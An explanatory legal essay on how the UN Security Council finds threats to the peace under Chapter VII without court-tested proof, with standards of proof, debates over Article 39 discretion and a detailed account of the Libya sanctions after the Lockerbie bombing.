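# Security Council findings of a threat to the peace without adjudicated proof, and their possible use against suspected AI training

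## The Charter powers and what counts as proof

The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. Under Chapter VII, the Council can find that a situation threatens the peace and then bind every member state to sanctions, without waiting for a court to establish the facts. For example, in *Security Council resolution 748* (1992), adopted on 31 March, it ordered all states to cut air links with Libya and stop supplying it with arms because Libya had not fully answered earlier requests over the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 above Lockerbie, Scotland.

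When the Security Council acted in 1992, no court had tested the criminal charges before it. The verdict on the bombing came almost nine years later, on 31 January 2001, from three Scottish judges in the High Court of Justiciary (*Lockerbie Verdict*, 2001). They convicted one Libyan, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, of murder after a trial of more than eight months (US Department of Justice, *Statement on Verdict in Pan Am 103 Case*, 2001), and acquitted his co-accused. The verdict did not reach anyone higher up in the Libyan government (American Society of International Law, *The Lockerbie Trial Verdict*).

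### The Council and its powers

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, although the United Nations Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union, whose seats the People's Republic of China and Russia now hold. The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, as China did over Libya in 1992.

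In Article 24, the member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, and agree that it acts on their behalf, to ensure "prompt and effective action". To the same end, Article 28 requires every Council member to keep a representative at the seat of the UN at all times, so that the Council can function continuously. Article 24 also requires the Council to respect the UN's purposes and principles, which is one of the legal limits on its discretion.

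Enforcement begins with Article 39, under which the Council determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. This determination usually appears in the preamble of a resolution. A threat to the peace is the lowest of the three conditions, and the Charter does not define it. After making a determination, the Council may recommend a course of action or decide on measures that states must carry out.

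Article 40 covers provisional measures, such as ceasefires and troop withdrawals, which the Council calls on the parties to take so that a situation does not get worse. These measures do not affect the parties' rights or claims, so the Council can tell a state to stop doing something without finding that it has broken the law. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter of the handbook *The UN Security Council and International Law*, covers two disputes about the article. One is whether the measures are binding, since "call upon" is normally the language of a request. The Council's practice suggests that they are. In 1948 it ordered a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40 and later reminded the warring parties that they had to obey. In 2006 it used the same article to make mandatory a suspension of nuclear work that the International Atomic Energy Agency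 (IAEA) had required of Iran.

The other dispute is whether the Council must make a determination before it orders provisional measures. The drafters intended that it should, and the handbook takes the same view. Yet the Council made no express determination when it demanded ceasefires between India and Pakistan in 1965 and between Israel and its neighbours in 1967, or when it invoked Article 40 against Iran. Some lawyers think those resolutions imply a determination. On that reading, the Council can use its Chapter VII powers without naming the threat it has found, so outsiders have little to check against the evidence.

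Courts also order "provisional measures", and the shared name causes confusion. A court's order protects the parties until the judges decide the case, but the Council can order provisional measures even if no judgment will follow.

Article 41 is the basis for sanctions. The Council may order states to interrupt trade, transport and communications with a country, wholly or in part, or to break off diplomatic relations. The list is open-ended, and the article does not require the measures to be temporary. The Council rarely used this power during the Cold War and has used it regularly since. Under Article 42, the Council may use armed force if it considers that sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". Because it may act on a judgment that sanctions "would be inadequate", the Council need not try them first.

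Two further articles make these powers effective. Article 25 commits member states to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 makes their Charter obligations prevail over those under any other international agreement. In the Libyan case the Council called on states to apply the sanctions regardless of any treaty, contract or licence dating from before 15 April 1992. A government that had promised Libyan aircraft landing rights in an aviation treaty therefore had to refuse them permission to land.

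### Who can bring a matter to the Council

Under Article 35, any member state may bring to the Council's attention a dispute, or a situation that might lead to international friction. A non-member may bring a dispute to which it is a party if it accepts the Charter's duties of peaceful settlement for that dispute. Under Article 99, the Secretary-General, the head of the UN's staff, may raise any matter which "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security.

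Treaty bodies can also refer cases to the Council. The IAEA's inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its Board of Governors reports non-compliance to the Council. These referrals usually come with a technical record, which a complaint from a rival government may lack, but the Council remains free to act on them or not.

None of these routes requires proof. The Council may investigate a dispute under Article 34 but need not do so before it makes a determination. Under Article 32, a state that is party to a dispute but not a Council member has a right to take part in the discussion, but not to vote. Council members that made the accusation may vote on Chapter VII measures.

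### Standards of proof in the courts

Adjudicated proof means facts that a court or tribunal has established after hearing both sides under a stated standard of proof. The standard of proof is the level of certainty the evidence must reach, while the burden of proof determines who has to produce the evidence and who loses if it falls short. Amanda Bills, a legal scholar at Lund University, examines both in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (2025). The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN's principal judicial organ and decides disputes between states. The table draws on Bills's study for the main standards.

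| Standard | What the evidence must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie | A case that holds up on a first look, before the court has heard the full evidence | The ICJ's interim orders in South Africa's genocide case against Israel |
| Balance of probabilities | That the claim is more likely true than not, a probability above 50% | An ordinary civil claim, such as one over an unpaid debt |
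| Clear and convincing | Distinctly more than a bare likelihood | An American civil case in which a person may lose civil liberties |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Near certainty, which commentators often put at 90 to 95% | A murder trial such as al-Megrahi's |
| Conclusive | A high degree of certainty about a grave charge, with no percentage attached | The *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States, in which the ICJ found evidence "highly suggestive" but not conclusive |
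| Fully conclusive | The ICJ's most demanding formula, for the charge that a state committed genocide | Bosnia's case against Serbia over the killings at Srebrenica |

The steps between these standards are less regular than a table makes them look. "Conclusive" and "fully conclusive" are the ICJ's terms, and the Court has not said where they stand relative to the criminal standard. Its Statute contains no standard of proof. The judges have developed their standards case by case, and Bills finds that they do so inconsistently and often without explaining their choice. They generally require more certainty for graver charges.

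The ICJ addressed the standard of proof in *Corfu Channel* (1949), its first judgment on the merits of a dispute. Britain accused Albania of laying the mines that had struck its warships in October 1946. The Court held that so grave a charge needed more certainty than the evidence gave. It still found Albania responsible, because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known of the minefield, and it had given no warning. Because much of the evidence lay in territory under Albania's exclusive control, the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The Security Council can choose to leave the facts to judges, as it did in this dispute when it recommended in April 1947 that the two states go to the ICJ.

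The highest standard of proof takes years to meet. The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar in November 2019 over the army's campaign against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. The ICJ ruled on 19 November 2026, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. The Court had never before found a state responsible for committing that crime, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The majority held that only a genocidal aim could reasonably explain the army's conduct, and it rejected counterinsurgency and forced displacement as alternatives.

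Courts can move faster when they accept less proof. In 2020 the ICJ had already ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence. South Africa filed its case against Israel in December 2023, and the court issued its first interim order in January 2024. The written arguments on whether Israel has committed genocide will run until May 2029, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). An interim order does not decide guilt, although Bills notes that journalists reported the January order as if it were a ruling on genocide.

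Neither the Charter nor the ICJ's Statute sets a standard of proof, but the Council and the Court differ more in procedure. At the ICJ, a claimant normally has to prove its own allegations, both parties have equal opportunities to submit and answer evidence, and the judges must give reasons. The Charter articles on determinations contain none of these requirements. Council members may vote for the same resolution on different views of the facts and need not explain which evidence persuaded them.

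### Why the drafters accepted this

The Charter's drafters had in mind the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, whose Council could not impose binding enforcement measures. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, where delegates settled the Charter's text, the major powers argued that peace needed a strong executive body, and China's representative recalled how powerless the League had been when Japan seized Manchuria. The delegates also declined to list the situations that would count as threats, because they expected such a list to cause argument and delay when states most needed to act together.

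They took a similar view of the order in which the Council could use its powers. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* records that the conference approved Article 40 on the understanding that the Council need not follow a fixed sequence and could call for enforcement measures at once. Article 40 is therefore not a compulsory first stage before sanctions and force. The nature of a threat is another reason for the Council to act before it is certain. A court trying the Lockerbie bombing has to decide who carried it out, whereas a threat concerns what may happen next, and war may break out before the Council can be sure.

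Decision theory, which Bills uses to explain why standards of proof differ, makes the trade-off easier to see. Let p be the probability that an accusation is true. Let W be the harm done by acting against a state that turns out to be innocent, and M the harm done by failing to act against a real threat. Acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, or, rearranged, when

p > W / (W + M).

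If a wrongful finding and a missed threat are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, the ordinary civil standard. If a wrongful finding is nineteen times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold rises to 0.95, close to the criminal standard. If a missed threat is four times as bad as a wrongful finding, it falls to 0.2. The Charter's drafters made no such calculation, but they designed the Council to act quickly, which makes most sense if delay is the worse mistake.

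That reasoning supports some measures better than others. A ceasefire or a temporary halt may do an innocent state fairly little harm, so a modest probability can justify it. A long trade embargo can do lasting damage, and a bombing campaign certainly does. By the same reasoning, the Council should want better evidence before ordering either, though the Charter leaves that judgment to the Council's members.

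### The kinds of evidence before the Council

The Council has acted on several kinds of evidence short of a court's findings, each with its own weakness. When it acted against Libya, prosecutors had gathered evidence and charged suspects, but no defence lawyer had yet challenged their case in court. Over Iran's nuclear programme, the Council had inspectors' reports based on measurements and records from the sites. Inspectors can report only on what they have managed to see, and gaps in their access make it hard to tell a secret weapons effort from poor cooperation.

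North Korea's nuclear tests belong to a different group, detected events. An underground explosion produces seismic waves that stations in many countries can record, so governments do not have to rely on one another's word that it happened. They cannot check intelligence this way. When governments accused Iraq of hiding weapons in 2002 and 2003, they could not show other Council members all their sources without compromising them. Early investigations carry a further risk that the first account of a crime may be wrong, which the Council faced after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 and again after the killing of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, in February 2005.

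## How much freedom Article 39 gives the Council

The standard of evidence the Council must meet before it acts depends on how much Article 39 leaves to its judgement. Lawyers agree that the article leaves a great deal, but they disagree about whether a determination could ever be unlawful and whether relying on false facts would make it so.

### What the drafters left open

The wording of Article 39 goes back to proposals that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drew up at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in 1944. At San Francisco the following year, Bolivia and the Philippines wanted to add a definition of aggression, with a list of acts to which the Council would have to respond. The idea had considerable support, but the committee responsible for enforcement rejected it. The committee argued in its report that methods of war were changing too fast for any list to be complete.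 It also warned that the Council might take unlisted acts less seriously, that an aggressor could plan around the definition, and that an automatic response to listed acts might bring enforcement too early. It therefore left the Council "the entire decision" on whether a situation meets any of the three conditions in Article 39.

*Petulant and Contrary* (2017), Tamsin Paige's doctoral thesis on how the permanent members use the term "threat to the peace", notes that attempts to define the term also failed. Other delegations wanted the Council's measures against threats to conform to justice and international law, but the sponsoring powers argued that the Council had to stop a war first and could apply those principles afterwards. In the final text of Article 1, the words "justice and international law" govern only the peaceful settlement of disputes, not the collective measures mentioned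 just before.

### The wide reading and the limited one

The jurist Hans Kelsen set out the wide reading of Article 39 in his commentary on the Charter, *The Law of the United Nations* (1950). In his view, the Council has complete discretion to decide what constitutes a threat to the peace. He argued that enforcement serves to maintain or restore peace, which is not necessarily the same as upholding the law. The Council may therefore act against a state that has broken no rule, and it need not act whenever a state breaks one. On this reading, a determination is a political judgement about what would keep the peace, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is legally correct.

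Some later writers went further. Paige quotes Inger Österdahl, who studied the Council's resolutions in the 1990s, as concluding that the Council "may basically decide or do anything it wishes" and remain within its legal framework. In 1999 Gabriël Oosthuizen argued, as a self-declared devil's advocate, that international law sets no limits on the Council's enforcement powers under Chapter VII.

De la Serna Galván (2011), in *Interpretation of Article 39 of the UN Charter (Threat to the Peace)*, rejected Oosthuizen's conclusion. She starts from the Council's duty under Article 24(2) to respect the UN's purposes and principles. The first purpose, in Article 1, is to take collective measures to prevent and remove threats to the peace. These words both give the Council its power and limit it, since a measure adopted for another purpose would fall outside them.

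De la Serna Galván next argues that the rules of treaty interpretation prevent the Council from calling whatever it likes a "threat to the peace". The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), whose rules largely restate customary law, requires states to read a treaty's words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning and in the light of the treaty's purpose. She also argues that the Council is bound by peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, from which no state may depart.

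The UN's purposes, peremptory norms and good faith constrain the Council to different degrees. The purposes are so broad that the Council can describe almost any finding as serving them. Peremptory norms mostly restrict what the Council does after a determination. An order to return refugees to torturers would breach one, but it is hard to see how merely finding a threat could. Good faith matters more for evidence, since the Council would plainly violate it by relying on an accusation it knew to be false or using one as a pretext. Lawyers who favour the limited reading usually infer from this, and from the word "existence" in Article 39, that a determination needs at least some basis in fact. The Charter does not state that requirement, and to prove bad faith, an outsider would have to know what the members believed when they voted.

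### What the Yugoslavia tribunal decided

Judges had to take a position on these readings in 1995. Two years earlier, the Council had used Chapter VII to create a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first person to stand trial there, argued that the Council had no power to set up such a court. The trial judges declined to examine the point. According to the summary in *Chapter VII. Decisions and Advisory Opinions of International Tribunals*, they regarded the finding of a threat in Yugoslavia as a "political, non-justiciable decision", meaning one no court can assess.

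The tribunal's Appeals Chamber disagreed. It held that it could examine the Council's action as far as needed to settle its own jurisdiction. This did not give it a general power to review the Council, and whether even the ICJ has such a power is still disputed. The appeal judges accepted that Article 39 gives the Council very wide discretion and that a threat to the peace is more a political concept than a legal one. But they denied that a body created by treaty could be free of all law. They reasoned that the Charter gives the Council specific powers and that a determination must at least stay within the UN's purposes and principles.

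The judges never had to apply that limit. War had broken out in Yugoslavia long before the Council created the tribunal, so nobody could seriously deny the facts. By his appeal, Tadić had also stopped contesting the finding of a threat and challenged only the Council's choice of remedy. The judges gave no example of a determination that would fail their test and did not say how a court should treat one based on a factual error.

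The ruling is more informative about what the term covers. The judges held that a civil war can threaten the peace even if no other state takes part. They relied on the Council's earlier practice, in cases such as the Congo, Liberia and Somalia, and on UN members' general acceptance of that practice. This reasoning helps the Council broaden the term over time, because when it describes a new kind of situation as a threat and other states go along with it, their acceptance becomes evidence that the term covers such situations.

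### Whether the facts are true and whether they amount to a threat

To make a determination under Article 39, the Council has to decide what has happened, for instance whether a state has enriched uranium in secret. It also has to decide whether that conduct, if real, threatens the peace. People who argue about the Council's discretion often treat these as one question, although a government may accept the Council's answer to the first and dispute its answer to the second.

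The Council's first debate on Article 39, in 1946, shows the difference between agreeing on the facts and finding a threat to the peace. Poland asked the Council to find that General Franco's government in Spain threatened the peace, and submitted documents on Franco's wartime support for Germany and on Spanish troops near the French border. A Council sub-committee investigated, and its account of the facts was consistent with Poland's. But it judged the regime only a "potential menace", short of what Article 39 requires, and the Council made no determination.

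When Senegal complained to the Council about Portugal in 1963, the facts were in dispute. Portugal still ruled colonies in Africa. China's representative said both governments might be telling the truth as they understood it, but he thought neither was a reliable source because each had a stake in the outcome. Paige found this preference for neutral fact-finders across the Council's debates.

The case for wide discretion is strongest on whether given facts amount to a threat. To decide that, the Council must predict how governments and armed groups will behave and judge how much risk is tolerable. Its fifteen members can reasonably disagree about both, and a court has no better way to settle the disagreement. The San Francisco committee's phrase "the entire decision" fits this question well, as does the Tadić ruling's description of a threat as a political concept.

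The Council's discretion is harder to defend when the question is what happened, such as who planted a bomb, because a vote cannot change the answer. Article 39 gives the Council the job of establishing the facts because someone has to do it before measures can follow, but that does not give the Council the power to invent them.

One possible defence of the Council comes from Kelsen's general theory of law, which holds that facts count in law only once a competent body has established them through a procedure that the law lays down. On that view, the Council's finding settles the facts for legal purposes, much as a jury's verdict does. The comparison is limited because a verdict gets its authority partly from the trial, and the Council needs no such procedure to make a determination.

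Because Council members must act in good faith, the legal effect of a false finding depends on why they made it. If they rely honestly on the best evidence they can get, their decision probably does not become unlawful when that evidence turns out to be wrong, since the Council exists to act before harm occurs. Members who know that a charge is false have no such defence. Carelessness is harder to judge, because the Charter has no rule on whether a decision is invalid when members voted without looking at evidence they could easily have obtained.

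The Council can word a determination so that it depends less on the disputed fact. It can cite a state's failure to answer a request, which is visible to everyone whether or not the underlying accusation is true. It can also cite the danger that suspicion creates. If one state is ready to attack another over a suspected weapons programme, there is a real risk of war even if the programme does not exist. The Council could then truthfully find a threat without deciding whether the suspicion is correct, although sanctions against the suspected state would be hard to justify on that basis alone.

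### What the Council has called a threat

By Paige's count, the Council found a threat to the peace only seven times between 1946 and 1986, a period with an estimated 73 wars between states. Such findings became much more frequent after the Cold War, and their subjects changed. In January 1992 the Council's members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could also threaten peace and security. The table gives examples from both periods.

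| Resolution | What the Council treated as a threat |
|---|---|
| 54 (1948) | The fighting in Palestine |
| 418 (1977) | South Africa's acquisition of arms, in view of its apartheid policies |
| 688 (1991) | The effects of Iraq's repression of its civilians, who were fleeing across its borders |
| 713 (1991) | The civil war in Yugoslavia |
| 841 (1993) | The situation in Haiti after a military coup |
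| 1373 (2001) | Any act of international terrorism |
| 1540 (2004) | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
| 2118 (2013) | The use of chemical weapons in Syria |
| 2177 (2014) | The extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa |

Unlike the earlier resolutions, 1373 and 1540 concern a type of conduct, wherever it occurs. Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from armed groups and other non-state actors. De la Serna Galván describes the two as the first resolutions to impose general duties on all states outside any particular crisis. Critics object that this amounts to legislation, which the Charter does not authorise, and that it binds states that had no say in it.

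General findings accuse no particular government, so no government has an alleged act to deny. Disputes over proof arise only later, when someone claims that a given person or state falls within the category a finding describes.

The Ebola resolution applied the term "threat to the peace" to the situation furthest from war. The Council found that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak threatened the peace, partly because it feared unrest in countries that had recently emerged from civil war. It imposed no sanctions and mainly asked states for medical help and an end to travel bans. In 2000 the Council had been more cautious about AIDS, warning only that the epidemic could put stability at risk if it went unchecked. China argued during the debates on AIDS that other international bodies should deal with the disease.

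The Council has also declined to use the term "threat to the peace" for the trade in small arms, sexual violence as a tactic of war, and piracy. It authorised action against pirates off Somalia, but relied on its existing finding about the Somali civil war. The Council therefore applies the term widely but not without limit, although its members' reluctance to agree on a finding explains the gaps better than any legal rule does.

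### How the permanent members use the term

Most scholars had judged these decisions arbitrary after reading the resolutions. Paige thought this was like judging a court by its orders without reading its reasons, because a resolution records only the compromise the members reached, so she read the transcripts of their meetings.

The Council met 7,091 times between 1946 and 2013. Using the UN's digest of the Council's practice, Paige identified 50 situations in which members had substantially debated whether a threat to the peace existed. The Council found a threat in 29 of them and did not in the other 21. She examined 26 of these situations in 22 case studies and classified each permanent member's public arguments for and against a finding. She counted an argument as a pattern if a member used it in at least three relevant cases and in at least a quarter of all relevant cases.

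She found no consistent definition for the Council as a whole, but each permanent member's approach was fairly stable. The United States first asks whether a situation is grave enough, an argument it used in 10 of the 22 case studies, and usually favours a finding. Britain also starts with gravity, then applies the law to the facts much as a common lawyer would. France is the least predictable and the most willing to find a threat. Russia most often objects that the proposed measures would not work, and gives great weight to self-determination. China takes the narrowest view, resists interference in a state's internal affairs, and sometimes abstains when the other permanent members agree.

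The sources of the facts also varied. UN officials or fact-finders supplied them, alone or alongside others, in 15 of the 22 case studies and in every one after 1993. Their involvement did not make the Council more likely to find a threat. In a few earlier cases the Council had only governments' accounts, and it still found a threat in three of them. Yugoslavia in 1991 and Haiti in 1993 had themselves asked for action. In the third case, Turkey and Iran reported refugees arriving from Iraq, and a UN report on Kuwait had described similar Iraqi abuses about a week before. The Council made no finding on Portugal's African territories in 1963 or Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1979, where hostile governments gave conflicting accounts. Paige cautions that two cases cannot establish a pattern, and a veto or the prospect of one affected both.

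The transcripts she relies on record how governments justify their votes in public, and their motives may differ. She classified the arguments alone and drew the patterns from the same cases they are meant to explain, so their value for prediction remains untested. The patterns also do not restrict anyone's discretion. China would break no rule by supporting intervention in a situation it would have called an internal affair last year, although this would surprise observers.

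### Whether the Council can unlawfully fail to find a threat

Debate about the Council's discretion usually concerns findings that go too far, but the Council can also be criticized for failing to make a finding. Under Article 39, it "shall determine" the existence of a threat. During the 1948 debates on Palestine, the United States argued that "shall" requires the Council to make a determination when a threat exists. If that is right, the Council can break the Charter by ignoring an obvious threat as well as by inventing one.

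The record partly supports the complaint. A UN committee recommended a finding on apartheid in March 1964 and again that May, but the Council took more than 13 years to make one. In Rwanda in 1994, it rejected the Secretary-General's recommendation to find a threat and send more peacekeepers, then reversed itself four weeks later, after mass killings of civilians had continued. Paige thinks the initial refusal probably contributed a good deal to the deterioration. In her sample, UN officials or fact-finders recommended a finding in seven cases. The Council acted late on apartheid and Rwanda and made no such finding in the other five.

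Al-Jbori (2026), in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, makes a similar charge about recent wars. The Council has made no determination on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, since Russia can veto one, or on the strikes that opened the wider war with Iran in February 2026. Al-Jbori concludes that findings depend more on the interests of the permanent members than on the facts. He overstates the case of Syria by claiming that the Council never agreed the threshold had been met. In 2013 the Council found that the use of chemical weapons there was a threat to the peace, though vetoes blocked wider action on the war.

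Defenders of the Council's discretion can reasonably reply that a duty to determine whether a threat exists is a duty to consider the question. Members who debate a proposal and vote it down have arguably done that. The Charter also allows a permanent member to veto a finding, and the San Francisco committee rejected the idea that certain events should automatically trigger a response. Even a finding would guarantee little, because Article 39 lets the Council follow it with only a recommendation.

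The reply is weaker when a member privately accepts that a threat exists but votes against a finding to protect an ally. De la Serna Galván cites Kurt Herndl's view that permanent members must exercise their office in good faith and in keeping with their special responsibility. Such a vote would be hard to reconcile with that duty, but bad faith would also be hard to prove, because the member can always say that it judged the situation differently. Österdahl pointed out another obstacle, which is that the Council produces no legal instrument when it declines to make a finding. A state under sanctions can contest the wording of a resolution, while the people whom a refusal leaves unprotected may have only the minutes of a meeting.

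## Acting on criminal charges: Libya and the Lockerbie bombing

The Council imposed sanctions on Libya in March 1992, more than three years after the Lockerbie bombing. The explosion on 21 December 1988 killed all 259 people on board Pan Am flight 103 and 11 in the town of Lockerbie. Nine days later the Council's president condemned the attack and asked all states to help catch those responsible, without naming anyone. In September 1989 another explosion destroyed a French airliner, UTA flight 772, over Niger. French investigators came to suspect Libyan officials of that attack, and the Council later dealt with the two bombings together.

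Lord Kennet, a member of Britain's upper house, recalled in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1992) that people had suggested Syrian or Iranian involvement in the Lockerbie bombing before Libya became a suspect.

### The charges and the demands

On 14 November 1991, after a police investigation of almost three years, Scotland's chief prosecutor announced that he had enough evidence to seek arrest warrants for two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Al Amin Khalifa Fhimah. An American grand jury indicted the same men. Prosecutors alleged that the two men, acting for Libya's intelligence services, had sent the bomb in an unaccompanied suitcase on an Air Malta flight to Frankfurt.

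On 27 November, Britain and the United States jointly demanded that Libya surrender everyone charged with the crime and accept responsibility for the actions of its officials. They also demanded that it disclose all it knew, give access to witnesses and evidence, including the remaining bomb timers, and pay compensation. The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), an order in a case that Libya later brought against Britain, reproduces the demand. Also on 27 November, the two governments joined France in demanding that Libya end all support for terrorism and prove this by concrete actions.

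The three governments took these demands to the Council, which met on 21 January 1992. The debate lasted just over three and a half hours, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Thirty-Third Meeting* (1992). Britain, one of the accusing states, held the presidency that month, so its ambassador, David Hannay, chaired the meeting.

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 731* (1992), which condemned both bombings, deplored Libya's failure to respond effectively and urged it to do so at once. The Council also asked the Secretary-General to seek Libya's cooperation, but it did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions.

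Libya objected to its accusers voting. Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council acts under Chapter VI, which concerns peaceful settlement. Britain, France and the United States voted anyway because they considered the matter a threat to international security rather than a dispute between governments. The January text would have passed without their votes, since twelve other members supported it, but the March text would not have.

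### What the other members had seen

A month before the meeting, the three governments had circulated letters containing the charges, the results of their investigations and their demands. Council members also had several letters from Libya. From these documents, members could learn what the prosecutors believed and what Libya denied, but not whether the evidence would hold up in court.

Jadalla Belgasem El-Talhi, the Libyan minister who addressed the Council, complained that nobody had made supporting evidence available. He said Libya had appointed two investigating magistrates, and the three governments had refused to send them the files. He also disputed the prosecutors' account of the suitcase, saying that Air Malta and the Maltese authorities had looked into it and concluded that the flight had carried no unaccompanied suitcase. The Council did not try to settle the point.

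None of the other members who explained their votes claimed to have examined the evidence themselves. Venezuela's ambassador said his government had relied heavily on three years of work by countries known for independent courts. He added that those courts had convicted nobody and had decided only that there was enough evidence for a trial. According to the UN Security Council's record, China's ambassador said the non-aligned members, those outside the main power blocs, worried that the Council might act solely on investigations certain countries had carried out unilaterally. Japan wanted the courts to clarify the facts, including any involvement of the Libyan state.

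Prosecutors had good reason to keep their files from Libya, since its officials were suspects and could have used the material to prepare a defence or pressure witnesses. That does not explain why no neutral body examined the evidence. The League of Arab States had proposed a joint commission with the UN to study all the documents, and Libya said it would accept a neutral inquiry. The Council could have appointed investigators under Article 34 before going further, but it asked the Secretary-General only to obtain Libya's compliance.

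The members were therefore trusting the institutions that had brought the charges. This was better than relying on a bare accusation, because a prosecutor and a grand jury had each judged the case strong enough to proceed. But bringing a charge requires much less proof than a conviction does.

### The wording of resolution 748

The Secretary-General reported on his contacts with Libya in February and March, and on 31 March the Council adopted resolution 748 under Chapter VII. Neither Pan Am flight 103 nor UTA flight 772 appears in its text. The Council found a threat to the peace in Libya's failure to prove "by concrete actions" that it had given up terrorism, and especially in the fact that it had still not fully met the requests made in resolution 731.

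This wording allowed the Council to impose sanctions without finding anyone guilty. Hannay had taken the same position in January, when he said that Britain was not asserting the suspects' guilt before their trial but did have serious evidence for them to answer in court. Members who doubted the prosecutors' case could still agree that Libya had not handed the men over, because Libya openly admitted it. It was also hard to describe a 1988 bombing as a threat in 1992, but Libya's refusal to cooperate was still going on. The determination would remain true even if a court later acquitted both suspects, since Libya would still have refused the requests.

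The main objection is that the requests presupposed guilt. By referring to the letters of December 1991, the Council made the demands in them binding, including the demands that Libya accept responsibility and pay compensation. A government can hand over a suspect it believes is innocent, but it does not normally pay for a crime before a court has decided who committed it. El-Talhi argued that the demands made sense only if the trial were already over and had found the Libyan state liable. He added that the accusers could hardly have a complete case if they still needed witnesses, names and timers from Libya.

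Neither the demand that Libya accept responsibility for its officials' actions nor the request for compensation is conditional on a court convicting the two men. The demand can be read more mildly, as asking Libya to promise to answer for the men if they were convicted, but that reading adds a condition that the text does not contain.

Libya also carried the burden of proof. It had to show by concrete actions that it had renounced terrorism, but the Council did not specify which actions would count. It also had to disclose all it knew about the bombing, and a government that had played no part in it could not have satisfied people who were convinced it was hiding something. Under resolution 748, the sanctions would last until the Council decided that Libya had complied. The Council would review them at least every 120 days, but each of the three accusing states could veto a decision to end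 them.

Baroness Chalker, the British minister who replied to Lord Kennet's criticisms in Hansard, defended this treatment of Libya by saying that the Council was dealing with Libyan involvement in terrorism over many years, beyond the two airliners. If that history was accurate, it was reasonable to demand proof that Libya had changed its conduct. But the Council did not set out the earlier acts in the resolution or identify the evidence for them.

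Despite its wording, the finding still depended partly on the original accusation. States often refuse to extradite their own citizens, and nobody calls this a threat to world peace. Libya's refusal was more serious only if its government had probably helped to bomb the aircraft and might do so again. The Council could prove the refusal without a court, but members had to take a view on the charges to judge how dangerous it was. Lord Bonham-Carter, who broadly supported the government in the same debate, conceded that the finding might be "a large claim to make on the basis of the evidence".

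### The vote and the sanctions

Ten members voted for resolution 748, and Cape Verde, China, India, Morocco and Zimbabwe abstained. All five had supported resolution 731 with reservations. China had hoped the earlier resolution would not lead to drastic action, and India had insisted that it set no precedent. Cape Verde's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens.

The resolution needed nine votes, so two more abstentions would have defeated it. Without the accusers, Britain, France and the United States, it would have had only seven. They could vote because the duty of parties to a dispute to abstain under Article 27(3) does not extend to Chapter VII.

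Lord Kennet thought the balance of power explained the result. He said Russia was waiting to hear how much American aid it would get, and China wanted to keep favourable access to the American market. He offered no evidence that either had traded its vote, and in January Russia had given its own reasons for wanting courts in the countries concerned to try the suspects.

The sanctions took effect on 15 April, which gave Libya two weeks to comply. They fell most heavily on aviation. States had to end air links with Libya, except for humanitarian flights that a Council committee approved. They also had to stop supplying and servicing Libyan aircraft and close the offices of Libyan Arab Airlines. Outside aviation, they had to end arms sales, withdraw their military advisers and cut the number of diplomats at Libyan missions. The sanctions did not restrict Libya's oil exports.

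### The argument from the Montreal Convention

Libya's best legal argument came from the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft that also bound Britain and the United States. Under Article 7, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. The treaty makes extradition subject to the law of the state that receives the request, and Libyan law forbade extraditing Libyans.

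Libya said it had done what the treaty required by claiming jurisdiction, taking steps to keep the men in the country and beginning an inquiry. It argued that Britain was breaking the treaty, because Article 11 obliges parties to give one another "the greatest measure of assistance" in criminal proceedings. Libya also invoked Article 14, which sends disputes about the treaty to arbitration and, if the parties cannot organise that within six months, to the International Court of Justice.

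Britain replied that the treaty gave Libya no exclusive right to try the men. Article 7 sets out the duties of the state where a suspect is found, and other states may also have jurisdiction. Britain also argued that the extradite-or-prosecute rule assumes the prosecuting state is independent of the crime. If the charges were true, a trial in Libya would make its authorities, in Chalker's words, "judge and jury and accused in the case". Finally, Britain denied that the disagreement concerned the treaty at all, arguing that the Council was responding to accusations of state terrorism.

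Lord Kennet pointed out that the treaty's wording does not exclude terrorism by states. He thought Britain had acted unwisely, though he did not claim it had acted illegally. In his view, the three governments should have used the treaty procedure first, won a judgment and then asked the Council to enforce it. By going straight to the Council, he said, they had acted like a government that decides criminal cases itself because it does not trust the judges. Lord Richard, from the same party, preferred the Council because it was much quicker, and because the dispute would probably have ended up there anyway after a failed arbitration and court case.

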